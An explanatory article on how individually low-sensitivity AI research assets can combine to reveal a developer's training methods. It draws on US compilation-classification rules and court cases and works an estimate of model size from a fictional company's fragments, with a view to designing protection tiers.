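# How low-sensitivity AI research assets reveal training methods when combined, and how protection tiers can account for it

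## AI research assets, protection tiers and the problem of combination

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, accumulate a lot of material about how they do it, including research papers and drafts, source code, configuration files for training runs, experiment logs, slides, chat messages and job postings. A security team can sort this material into protection tiers, which are levels of sensitivity that determine who may see an asset and how staff store and share it. The team usually classifies each item separately, based on the harm that would follow if an outsider read it.

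Someone who holds several items can learn things that no single item contains. A log with a chip count and a slide with a quantity of data may each deserve a low tier, but a rival with both, plus a few similar items, may be able to work out a good deal about how the company trains its models. Governments have argued about this problem since at least the 1950s, and US rules now allow officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something more.

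### What a developer holds besides the weights

The best-known asset that an AI developer keeps secret is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The weights are easy to locate because they sit in large files, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers and off employees' laptops. The know-how that produced the weights is harder to locate because it isn't confined to one set of files.

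*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, calls this know-how algorithmic insight. An algorithmic insight is a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable, cheaper to train or easier to deploy. The definition covers the whole life of a model, including new architectures, better ways of cleaning training data at scale, and tricks that make a finished model run faster. It also covers methods used after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. The experts RAND consulted also valued knowing what does not work, which can spare a rival a failed experiment.

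Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude the weights themselves, raw datasets and computing power from the definition. They also exclude general knowledge that is already public, such as the idea of backpropagation (the standard method for computing how to adjust a network's weights), unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. The remaining assets are still valuable. The paper cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

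An asset is an item a security team can label, such as a file, a message or a web page, and an insight is what a competent reader can learn from it.

### How a tier scheme labels the assets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISLs) for protecting algorithmic insights, each matched to an attacker capability. Formal labels, such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", enter the framework at the third level, which should hold off organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. A developer chooses an item's label by asking how much disclosure would hurt the developer's competitive position and what security risks would follow. The label then guides who must approve access, where the item may be stored and how closely the developer logs its use. It can also determine the item's compartment, which is a body of information with its own access list.

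Software can enforce part of this. If a file is labelled with a file-system tag, the operating system can block programs from copying the file to an unapproved folder or syncing it to an outside cloud account.

RAND leaves each developer to decide which assets get which label. The assignments below only illustrate what a sensible reviewer might choose when looking at each asset by itself.

| Asset | What it typically contains | Plausible label |
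|---|---|---|
| Draft research paper | A method and its test results, often in more detail than the published version | Restricted until publication |
| Source code | The method in working form | Highly restricted for the core training code, internal for everyday tools |
| Configuration file | Settings for one run, such as the data mixture and the layout of the hardware | Restricted, or internal where the settings look routine |
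| Experiment log | Run names, start and stop times, chips used, error messages | Internal |
| Slides | Headline figures for colleagues or management | Internal |
| Chat messages | Questions, answers, pasted snippets of code | Whatever the channel's default is, usually internal |
| Job posting | Skills and projects connected with a vacancy | None, since it is public |

A few of these assets are hard to label. Nobody reviews a chat message before sending it, so its label comes from the channel and has little to do with the content. A job posting has to describe the work in enough detail to attract qualified people. Machines produce more logs than a person could read, so a blanket label is the only practical option.

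### Six properties of an insight

Since insights differ so much, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each by six properties: size, access, medium, observability, transferability and shelf life.

Size means how much information an insight contains and how intricate it is. A new prompt format takes a few sentences to explain, while a purpose-built training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Small insights are harder to protect because one person can memorise them. Access means how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A research team of five can keep a secret, but many techniques are useless until engineers and infrastructure staff also know them, and each additional person could leak them.

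Medium is where the insight is stored, such as a design document, source code, the weights, a slide deck or a person's memory. It determines which kinds of theft are possible. Observability is the extent to which an outsider can detect the insight from the finished system's behavior. Someone who measures a model's response times and studies its outputs may infer part of its architecture, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

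An insight's value to a thief depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. A transferable insight works across different model families, types of hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which can range from weeks to years. It ends when something better comes along or another laboratory finds the same thing independently.

Model weights are large and unwieldy, but the most valuable insights don't seem to be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

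### Why labels on single files miss an insight

Medium causes the most trouble for a tier scheme because the same insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe, the combination of techniques and settings that a developer uses to train a model, exists as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in the minds of the people who developed it. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to reveal the recipe in conversation. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular security controls to particular types of insight. Any such matching would be incomplete and might mislead.

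Ordinary work also spreads copies to more places. In a scenario from the same study, a researcher at an imaginary company wants to know how the efficiency of a training recipe depends on the data. She asks a colleague on Slack, who pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. A "highly restricted" label on the original repository doesn't protect either copy. Email attachments, notebooks, abandoned code branches and old conference drafts can hold more copies.

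In the US government's nuclear secrecy rules, the Department of Energy's order *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge itself as opposed to the document or material" that contains it. On that view, an official classifies the knowledge first, then marks a document according to the knowledge it contains. The order also allows people who black out classified passages before releasing a document to black out nearby unclassified words, if a reader could otherwise use those words to reconstruct what is missing.

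A scheme that starts from files can go wrong in two ways. In the first, a stray copy of the full insight sits in a file whose label is too low, and a more careful search would find it. In the second, no single file contains the insight. One document describes a method without saying where the company uses it, another shows that a codenamed method went into the flagship model, and a third gives the scale of the run. A reviewer can correctly label each document by what it would disclose alone, and somebody who reads all three may still learn what the company wanted to hide. Checking individual files more carefully will not help, because none of them is mislabelled.

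### Compilation, association and mosaic effect

Writers on secrecy have several words for this kind of disclosure and do not always keep them apart.

A compilation is a collection of existing items that a reviewer judges as a whole. Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1993), a chapter of a reference work on US government secrecy, discusses a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but a list of the locations of all 500 is classified. The items on the list are all of one kind, and the list is classified because of how many it contains.

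An association is a link between two items that is sensitive even though each item is harmless alone. It doesn't depend on how much information is collected. Quist's *Classification of Associations of Information* (1993) gives the example of an expert in a narrow technology who visits a facility that does secret work. The expert's specialty may be well known in the field, and the facility's existence may be public. But if the facility's interest in that technology is classified, an entry in the visitors' log would reveal it. Such visitors usually travelled under false names, as they often did during the Manhattan Project.

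The mosaic effect is the disclosure of sensitive information through combining items that do not disclose it separately. The Office of Management and Budget's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), which instructs US agencies on publishing their data, treats it as a risk to privacy, national security and law enforcement. Nextgov's *Data.gov Plus Facebook Could Cause Privacy Concerns* (2011) reported an example from Vivek Kundra, then the US government's chief information officer, in which someone combines a federal health study on how common a disease is with Facebook posts and identifies the one person in a small town who has it.

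The health study shows why the third term is needed. A compilation is an object, such as a list or a folder, that its owner can label. In Kundra's case, the government had no compilation to label, because a stranger combined the material and half of it was never under the government's control. This is why the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before they release potentially sensitive data of their own.

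The boundary between compilation and association is less firm. Quist treats them separately, with a chapter for each. A US federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, combines them by allowing officials to classify a compilation when it reveals "an additional association or relationship". Both can matter at an AI developer, where a year of experiment logs is a compilation and a single line connecting a published method to an unreleased model is an association.

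### Six fragments from a fictional developer

Dunmore AI is a fictional company, and its figures are invented. It wants to keep the training methods of its one flagship model secret. It labels its assets one at a time, and six of them have received a low-sensitivity label or none.

(A) The software that schedules work on Dunmore's computing cluster automatically writes a job log, which is labelled internal. The log records that one training run used 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of AI training, for 100 days. It also records that all the chips were of one commercially available type. The log identifies the run only by a number, so a reader can tell that the run was large but not which model it produced, how efficiently the chips worked or what data went in.

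(B) A line in a configuration file, labelled internal, gives the hardware utilisation as 40 per cent. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that a run turns into useful training work. A reader can learn something about the quality of Dunmore's engineering from this figure, but not how many chips there were or how long they ran.

(C) A slide from an all-staff talk, labelled internal, gives the size of the flagship model's training data as 24 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It does not give the data's sources, its order or the size of the model.

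(D) In a public job posting, Dunmore advertises for an engineer to maintain a "staged data curriculum", which is a planned sequence of training data with a different mixture at each stage. A reader learns that somebody at Dunmore trains models this way, but not which model is involved, how many stages there are or what goes into them.

(E) The list of experiment names in the researchers' tracking tool is labelled internal. It includes entries such as "flagship-juniper-07" and "flagship-saltmarsh-02". A reader learns that Dunmore has tried methods called Juniper and Saltmarsh on its flagship model, but not what either method is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers to treat the key that matches codewords to their content as sensitive in its own right, and Dunmore keeps that key elsewhere.

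(F) is the public abstract of a published paper. In it, several Dunmore researchers describe a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and report that on small test models it reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps than a standard one. A reader learns that the optimiser exists and works at small scale, but not whether Dunmore uses it in any model of its own.

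## How governments classify compilations of unclassified information

The US rule for collections like Dunmore's is in section 1.7(e) of Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which sets out how the executive branch classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, was one of the most thorough critics of classifying such collections. He thought that when unclassified items together reveal a secret, someone has probably mislabelled one of them.

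### The test in section 1.7(e)

The rule is a single sentence. An official who applies it has four things to establish:

1. Every item in the compilation is unclassified by itself. If one item is already classified, the official does not need section 1.7(e), because the document takes at least the level of its most sensitive item.
2. Together, the items reveal "an additional association or relationship". This is the added factor, and the official has to be able to say what it is.
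3. The added factor meets the ordinary standards for classification, as it would have to if somebody wrote it down in a sentence of its own.
4. No single item already reveals it. If one does, the official should classify that item and leave the rest alone.

The third step is the most demanding because section 1.1 of the order sets four conditions. Only an official with "original classification authority" may classify something for the first time. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities of installations. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, officials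 must leave it unclassified.

The National Archives' *Developing and Using Security Classification Guides* (2018), a handbook for the officials who write classification rules, gives an example in which a mission and a geographic location are each unclassified, but a document containing both is Secret. The combination reveals where the mission takes place, which neither item reveals alone. The same reasoning applies at higher levels, as in a second example where the mission and the location are each Secret but Top Secret together.

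The handbook's third example is harder to reconcile with the test. One report of a theatre-wide outage is unclassified, but two or more in the same document are Secret. Two reports may begin to show how often a system fails, or which parts fail together. An official who followed section 1.7(e) strictly would have to name the relationship that the second report adds, but the handbook doesn't name it.

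Most people who mark government documents have no original classification authority. They take their markings from other classified documents or from a classification guide, a table that lists pieces of information and their classification levels. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) therefore tells the official in charge to decide about compilations and record the decisions in the guide, clearly enough that users know what is classified, at what level and for how long. This works only for combinations that someone foresaw. The manual also lets offices restrict an unclassified guide, because the guide's contents may identify critical information when taken together.

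The order is still in force. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act notes that the Trump and Biden administrations retained it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees classification across the executive branch. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director described the order as the source of the current rules. There is no sign of an amendment to section 1.7(e). In early December 2026, ISOO's list of current notices still included a 2017 notice on compilations. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* summarises that notice as explaining when a compilation needs an original classification decision and who must make it.

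The same sentence appeared in the previous order, number 13292, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it reported on a set of Navy instructions from July 2008. The Navy instructed its classifiers to consider compilation whenever they updated a guide, because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation called classification by compilation a disputed policy that is open to misuse, since it depends even more on subjective judgement than ordinary classification does.

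### Quist's case against the practice

Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* predates section 1.7(e). Ronald Reagan's order, then in force, required classifiers to consider the harm a disclosure could do "either by itself or in the context of other information". Some officials took that phrase as permission to classify compilations, but Quist thought it referred only to associations.

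Quist reasoned that when officials leave an item unclassified, they have decided that they need not keep it from an adversary. The adversary can then obtain that item and others like it, and make the same compilation without spying. Classifying the government's own copy costs money without protecting the information. It also teaches staff not to take classification markings seriously, which Quist considered just as damaging.

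Quist then divides compilations into two kinds, according to what the compiler contributed. In the first kind, the compiler adds no substantive value. Examples are a table of road distances copied from public maps, a township map drawn from land records and an alphabetical directory made from an unsorted file of names. A clerk could produce any of these. They are convenient, but they contain nothing beyond the original items. Under Quist's rule, officials should not classify them if all their components, including the context, are unclassified.

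The second kind of compilation adds the compiler's own knowledge. A technical handbook depends on an expert's judgement about which measurements to trust, and a review article includes the reviewer's criticisms. Quist would allow officials to classify such a compilation if the expert's contribution is secret in itself or becomes secret when combined with the older material. He thinks officials should evaluate any document this way, so he sees no need for a special rule about compilations.

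For the first kind, Quist relies on what classification officers call the keystone principle. Department of Energy guides forbid dividing information that is classified under the Atomic Energy Act so finely that all the components are unclassified. Quist compares the secret to a classified photograph cut up like a jigsaw puzzle. At least one key piece, the keystone item, has to stay classified, or anyone who collects the pieces can see the picture. Quist concludes that if every piece is truly unclassified, combining them cannot produce a secret.

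The principle had a long history in the nuclear programme. In 1958 a bulletin of the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, stated that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified", so if a whole area is secret, at least some of the data in it must be secret too. A more careful bulletin in 1959 warned that data which seem unclassified individually may reveal a secret through their association with a particular programme, or by adding up to a significant quantity or rate.

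The 1959 bulletin also describes a remedy for the second problem. Suppose that a plant's monthly shipping records are each too small to matter, but the yearly total is secret. The Commission's answer is to classify enough of the monthly records that nobody can work out a revealing total from the rest. Each classified record will look unremarkable by itself, but the bulletin states that it is not overclassified, because a marking should be based on what the record discloses together with other information.

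The Commission had not always taken this position. In a 1950 letter, which Quist quotes in the 1991 version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, it told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to any file or depository of separate Secret documents that someone could combine to calculate Top Secret information accurately. Quist gives this as an example of improper classification. By his rule, the contractor should have raised the classification level of some of the documents.

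### Errors in labelling single items

Quist knew that officials sometimes assembled unclassified items and found that together they revealed a secret. He argued that in most such cases the guidance for the individual items was incomplete because it did not list every inference an expert could draw. A classifier should always assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and already knows all the related information that the government has released. Someone who labels an item with that reader in mind will notice when it supplies the last fact needed to infer a secret.

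In one of Quist's examples, the Defense Department sometimes classified lists of unclassified research project titles, reasoning that a full list showed the direction of its secret research. Quist argues that if the direction is secret and the titles reveal it, the titles themselves should have been classified, because an adversary can otherwise collect them one at a time.

Quist also had a theory, which he admits is oversimplified, about why the Defense Department needed the idea of compilation more than the Department of Energy did. Defense rules required a separate marking on each paragraph of a document. A classifier who looks at one paragraph at a time can easily miss what several reveal in combination until they appear together. The department then had to use compilation to correct a mistake that its own marking system encouraged. The Department of Energy didn't mark nuclear secrets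 paragraph by paragraph, partly for this reason.

There is a problem with the argument as a whole. The keystone principle is an instruction to classifiers, but Quist uses it as if it guaranteed that they had followed it. If a set of unclassified items does reveal a secret, he concludes that one of the items was not "truly" unclassified. Nothing could count against a claim of that form. (His further argument, that items which do no damage separately must do none together, assumes the point in dispute.)

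Classifying a single item can also disrupt routine work. In the National Archives' example, an official who followed Quist's advice for compilations would have to classify either the mission or the location. If the location were classified, nobody at the base could order supplies to it by ordinary means. Section 1.7(e) lets the official leave both facts unclassified and classify only the document that joins them. This helps if an adversary is unlikely to find both facts separately and connect them. If both are easy to find, the marking achieves little, as Quist argues.

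Quist would probably have accepted this example, because "mission X takes place at location Y" is an association, and he did not object to classifying associations. He therefore already allowed, as associations, much of what the order authorises as compilations. His disagreement with the order is about compilations whose only novelty is their size or completeness.

### The "added factor" and the problem of complete lists

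In 1982, the Defense Department held that a compilation of unclassified items should normally stay unclassified, but that officials could classify it in unusual circumstances if the combination provided "an added factor". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, used similar language and gave two examples of facts that may be secret: that the information is complete for its purpose, and that it represents an official evaluation.

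Completeness is the strongest argument for the Defense Department's position. Suppose a list names nine suppliers of a component. Each name may be public, but someone who knows the list is complete also knows that there is no tenth supplier. An adversary who collects the nine names separately doesn't learn this, since he can't tell when to stop looking. Classifying the official list therefore protects something, even though every entry is available elsewhere. Quist cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance in support of his own rule, because the Commission asks for something added during compilation. But the guidance is awkward for him, because certifying that a list is complete may take no more than a clerk with access to all the files.

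Rules that classify complete lists are hard to apply, though. Quist describes guides for communications security equipment under which a single inventory report was unclassified, but a "substantially complete" listing of the materials at a facility was classified. He asks whether "substantially complete" means 75, 85, 95 or 99 per cent, and the same question applies to the missile silos. Whoever applies the guide has to choose a number, which is an original classification decision that most users of a guide have no authority to make.

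The Defense Department had faced similar criticism in 1956, from a committee of retired senior officers that studied its classification practices under Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense. The committee cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as an example of attempting "to do the impossible" by trying to keep secret what the department could no longer withhold.

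The Department of Defense has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. Under its 2025 manual, officials should avoid classifying data merely because a significant amount of it is available in one place, unless they can explain the damage to national security. A compilation qualifies only when its portions reveal something together that they do not reveal separately. The number of items alone would not justify classification, but a certified complete list could still qualify if the official can explain what its completeness reveals.

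### Why Quist rejected an exception for effort

Some compilations reveal nothing new but take years to produce. Quist considered an exception for them, under which officials would classify a compilation if it had required substantial effort and an adversary would need about the same effort to reproduce it. The idea has a respectable basis, since governments classify scientific measurements that an adversary could make itself, to force it to spend the money and time. Manhattan Project officials considering what to declassify used 15 person-years as a yardstick for substantial effort.

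Quist rejected the exception. He argued that the accepted practice covers data that take scientific or technical expertise to obtain, while the exception would cover compilations that need patience but no expertise. A compilation that does need expertise belongs to his second kind, and officials can classify it on that ground. He found support in copyright law, where most US courts of appeals held that labour alone does not make a collection of facts eligible for protection. A minority of decisions had protected the compiler's labour, mainly to stop others from benefiting from the work without doing it themselves.

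The analogy with copyright is weak. Judges have a reason to disregard routine work because copyright is meant to reward originality, but secrecy is meant to deny an adversary something useful. A ready-made compilation saves the adversary 15 person-years of work, whether physicists or clerks would have done it. Quist's opening argument is better. He says that officials should not protect a collection if they are willing to release everything in it.

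### The argument in court

Most disputes over compilations reach US courts through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its first exemption covers records that officials have properly classified, so a judge may have to decide whether a list of unclassified items qualifies.

The language used in these disputes comes from two 1970s opinions, although neither concerned such a list. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the government sought to stop Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, from publishing secrets he had sworn to keep. The appeals court upheld an order requiring him to submit his writing to the agency for review, saying that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued, alleging that the government had intercepted their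 communications. The court accepted the government's claim that confirming or denying the interceptions would expose state secrets, and compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces.

Quist examined four cases that did concern lists. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a requester wanted the indexes to the Technical Abstract Bulletin, in which the department listed the titles of technical reports on its research. The titles were unclassified, even when the reports were classified. The department had published the indexes openly for several years, then began to classify them, arguing that they showed where defence research was heading. The court ordered it to release all the unclassified entries, which meant every title, so the department released the whole document. Quist treats the result as support for his position, but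 the court never ruled on whether a compilation of unclassified information can be classified.

The requester in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) asked for a list of two series of presidential policy papers, with their numbers and exact titles, going back to January 1969. The council refused, even after he narrowed his request to the unclassified titles. Its staff argued that the full list would show foreign analysts which issues worried the US government and how it reacted to events. The court agreed that the council could withhold the entire list, but added that the requester could still ask for any existing list that gave the unclassified titles in "scrambled" order.

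The remark about order suggests that the sequence worried the court more than the titles did. A reader who knows when each study began can match it to what was happening in the world that week. Quist concludes that the dates were substantive value added by the compiler, so the case fits his rule. The fit seems weaker than he claims, because sorting papers by date is clerical work, much like alphabetizing a directory, and he had offered the directory as an example of a compilation with no value added. The association between each title and its date explains the result better.

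In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked the Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The Army replied that this statement referred to the raw data, and that in any case the full set was more sensitive. The trial court ordered release, pointing out that different people could obtain the whole set by each asking for one unit's ratings. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt early and stopped providing ratings.

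The appeals court reversed the decision. It relied on sworn statements from three generals that the Army had always regarded the information as classified, and it deferred heavily to the Army's reading of its own regulation. It also accepted the argument about the added factor. After first refusing the reporter, the Army had rewritten the regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, the remedy Quist would have recommended from the start.

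Quist is inconsistent about the *Taylor* decision. In his main text, he says it fits his rule because the court found an added factor. In a note, he objects that there was no added factor, since anyone could deduce the Army's overall combat potential from the 168 ratings. The note is more convincing, but it also shows how much his rule would exclude from classification, since the Army's overall readiness is surely a more valuable secret than that of any one unit.

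In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the department was again withholding the Technical Abstract Bulletins as a compilation, and a trial judge had ruled for it without a trial. The appeals court accepted that a compilation can be classified, although it described the idea as classification in context. But it set the ruling aside and sent the case back for findings of fact, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that any public library might hold. By the time the trial court reconsidered the case, the department had replaced the bulletins with a version that left out certain information. The Quaker group that had brought the case argued that the department could make the same cuts in the old issues and release them. The court denied the request.

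The requester did not obtain the list in any of the three cases after *Florence*. The appeals court's 1987 question was good because it directly tests Quist's practical objection that marking the bulletin protects very little if the entries are already in the library.

### Whether anyone can check a mosaic claim

The legal scholar David Pozen criticised this line of decisions in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He accepted that adversaries can combine innocuous facts, but argued that agencies make mosaic claims that nobody can falsify and that judges defer to them too readily. To show that a document would not complete an adversary's picture, a requester would need to know what the adversary already holds and what the picture contains, and both are secret. An agency can therefore make the claim about almost any document.

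Later rulings support the worry about deference. The Department of Justice's guide reports that courts accept that an agency's prediction of harm is "always speculative to some extent", and ask only whether it is reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith. In a 2017 case, the government withheld printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials, arguing that they could reveal national security information not evident from each document alone. The court found this reasonable. Judges do sometimes reject an agency's prediction, as in a 2018 case about Defense Department records, where the court accepted the predicted harm for some records but not for others.

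Fredman, who spent 36 years at the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* (2025) after a news report that the CIA had sent the White House an unclassified email listing everyone it had hired in the previous two years. The list gave first names and the initial of each surname, which officials hoped would be enough to protect the new employees, many of whom worked on China. Former officials said an adversary could match the names against driving licence records, social media and data from the universities where the agency recruits.

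According to Fredman, CIA officers learn from their first day that items can combine in this way, and that they must assume foreign services have penetrated every unclassified system. They therefore must not use ordinary email or telephone to share any unclassified information that could form part of a mosaic. The rule doesn't require proof that a particular adversary holds the other pieces, and waiting for proof would be foolish because the first evidence might be a blown cover.

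This explains why a careful service behaves as it does, but it doesn't answer Pozen's objection. Fredman describes plausible ways of identifying people but gives no case in which an adversary used them. A habit of caution also does less harm than a legal power to withhold, because an officer who declines to send an email has other channels, while a citizen whose request is denied gets nothing. Fredman also says that the names of CIA employees and the pace of hiring are in many instances classified on their own, and to that extent the agency already follows Quist's advice to protect the individual items.

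### What carries over to a company

A company can use the four steps of section 1.7(e) with few changes. Dunmore's reviewers would ask whether a set of items reveals a further fact about its training methods, whether that fact would deserve a higher protection tier if somebody wrote it down, and whether any single item already reveals it. The requirement to describe the damage is also worth keeping, because a reviewer who can only say that the folder "feels sensitive" has not found an added factor.

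Quist's imaginary reader is just as useful. Dunmore's reviewers should picture an experienced engineer at a rival laboratory who has read everything Dunmore has published. The keystone principle also applies, and Dunmore already uses it for experiment names, where the keystone item is the key to the codenames.

Quist's main objection to protecting compilations is weaker inside a company. He reasons as if the adversary can get any unclassified item. That is true of Dunmore's job posting and its published abstract, and restricting a document that merely quotes the two would achieve nothing. But an "internal" log is still behind a login. A rival may obtain one internal item through a careless employee without obtaining the rest, so it can make sense to guard the place where they are all kept together. The 1950 letter about files of Secret documents, which Quist thought improper, is closer to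 Dunmore's situation than the bulletins he preferred, because it dealt with the effect of storing papers together when each already had some protection.

Other parts of the government's system have no counterpart at a company. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, but one of a company's main reasons for secrecy is to keep an advantage over competitors. An agency may also have to defend its decision before a judge, although the judge may be deferential. No outsider can use the Freedom of Information Act to demand Dunmore's experiment logs, so nobody outside the company will test a claim that a harmless-looking file completes a mosaic.

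Companies can protect some compilations as trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers* (1965), a US appeals court held that a trade secret "can exist in a combination of characteristics and components" even if each component is in the public domain. The combination must be unique and give its owner a competitive advantage. Quist reads this as support for his rule, since a string of common workshop practices does not qualify unless somebody has added an insight.

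The doctrine suits training recipes well. Dunmore's recipe might consist entirely of published methods, such as an optimiser from one paper and a data schedule from another, but a rival would not know which methods Dunmore chose, in what order it used them or with what settings. Courts give no credit for the labour of gathering public material, so a reading list does not become a trade secret just because it took a year to compile. They do consider the research and development that went into a new process, so months of experiments to find out which published methods work together would help Dunmore's case.

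Even so, trade secret law covers only some of the ways a recipe can become known. Dunmore could sue a former employee who took the combination to a competitor, but not a competitor who worked it out from the job posting and the published paper, because the law allows anyone to discover a secret by honest means.

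## How separate facts combine into new information

A reader has to do some work on separate facts to get new information from them, so Quist's comparison of a secret to a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces only have to lie next to each other, is a little misleading. There are at least four ways to do this work, and Dunmore's fragments allow all of them. A reader can calculate an unknown quantity from known ones (arithmetic), join two records that refer to the same thing (association), rule out possibilities until few remain (elimination), or build many small records into a total or a trend (accumulation).

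### Arithmetic

In a guide to estimating how much computation went into a model, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods. One starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. The other starts from the model. When a model processes a token, each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so training costs roughly six operations per parameter per token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the result the standard approximation:

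total operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Since both methods estimate the same total, someone who knows the hardware-based estimate and D can solve for N, even if nobody at the company wrote N down.

Fragment A gives 20,000 chips, 100 days and a commercially available chip type, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed of such chips. For Nvidia's H100, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses a figure of 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Suppose that Dunmore's chips are similar, and round the speed to 10¹⁵. Fragment B gives a utilisation of 40 per cent, and there are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days:

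20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Fragment C gives the token count, 24 trillion. Dividing the number of operations by 6 × 24 trillion yields an N of about 480 billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, this figure counts only the active ones, so the full model could be several times larger.

A reader without Fragment B can guess it, so it matters less than it seems. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts typical utilisation for large runs at around 30 to 50 per cent. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The much smaller run in *Deep Ignorance* reached 56 per cent.

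| Utilisation | Where the reader gets it | Operations | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 360 billion |
| 40% | Fragment B | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 480 billion |
| 50% | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 600 billion |
| 56% | *Deep Ignorance* | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 670 billion |

A rival needs only A and C to work out whether the flagship has closer to 50 billion or 500 billion active parameters. A and C therefore form a revealing set, which is a group of items that together disclose a protected fact but would not if any one were missing. B belongs to the set only if Dunmore is trying to hide a more precise figure.

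A reader could not reliably guess C, because developers use very different ratios of tokens to parameters. Meta's researchers trained many small models to find the best balance between the two, and found that the best number of tokens grows roughly as the 0.53 power of the operations available. Scaled up to Dunmore's run, their result suggests about 23 trillion tokens, and so about 500 billion parameters. That is very close, but only because Dunmore's model happens to have the proportions that Meta found best. Other developers train small models on far more data. *ÜberWeb* lists a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 at Dunmore. Without C, a reader who assumed Meta's proportions would greatly overestimate the size of such a model.

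The approximation is accurate enough. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, Meta's experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Dividing the budget by six times the tokens gives 383 billion parameters, about 5 per cent too low. The other assumptions are less reliable. Many chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format, so a wrong guess about the format could make the answer wrong by a factor of two, more than any plausible error about utilisation would. The 100 days may include time when the chips were waiting for repairs. The reader also has to assume that the numbered run in the log produced the flagship model, though a company with one flagship is unlikely to use 20,000 chips for 100 days on anything else.

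### Association

Fragment E shows that Dunmore has tried something called Juniper on its flagship. Fragment F, the published abstract, describes a new optimiser. If the two fragments have no word in common, a reader can only guess that they are connected. But if the inventors kept the optimiser's working name when they published, the abstract calls it Juniper too, and anyone who reads both fragments knows that Dunmore has tried the published optimiser on its flagship. The abstract then explains the codename in this entry, just as the key to Dunmore's codenames would.

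The reader still doesn't know whether Dunmore adopted the optimiser. The name "flagship-juniper-07" may refer to a seventh attempt, and researchers seldom try something seven times if it plainly doesn't work, but that is a guess about their behaviour.

At a 1989 workshop summarised in Lunt's *Research Directions in Database Security, II* (1990), Gary Smith of George Mason University gave a starker example. The number 17.3 is not classified, but its connection with the label "yield" and the name of a weapon may be.

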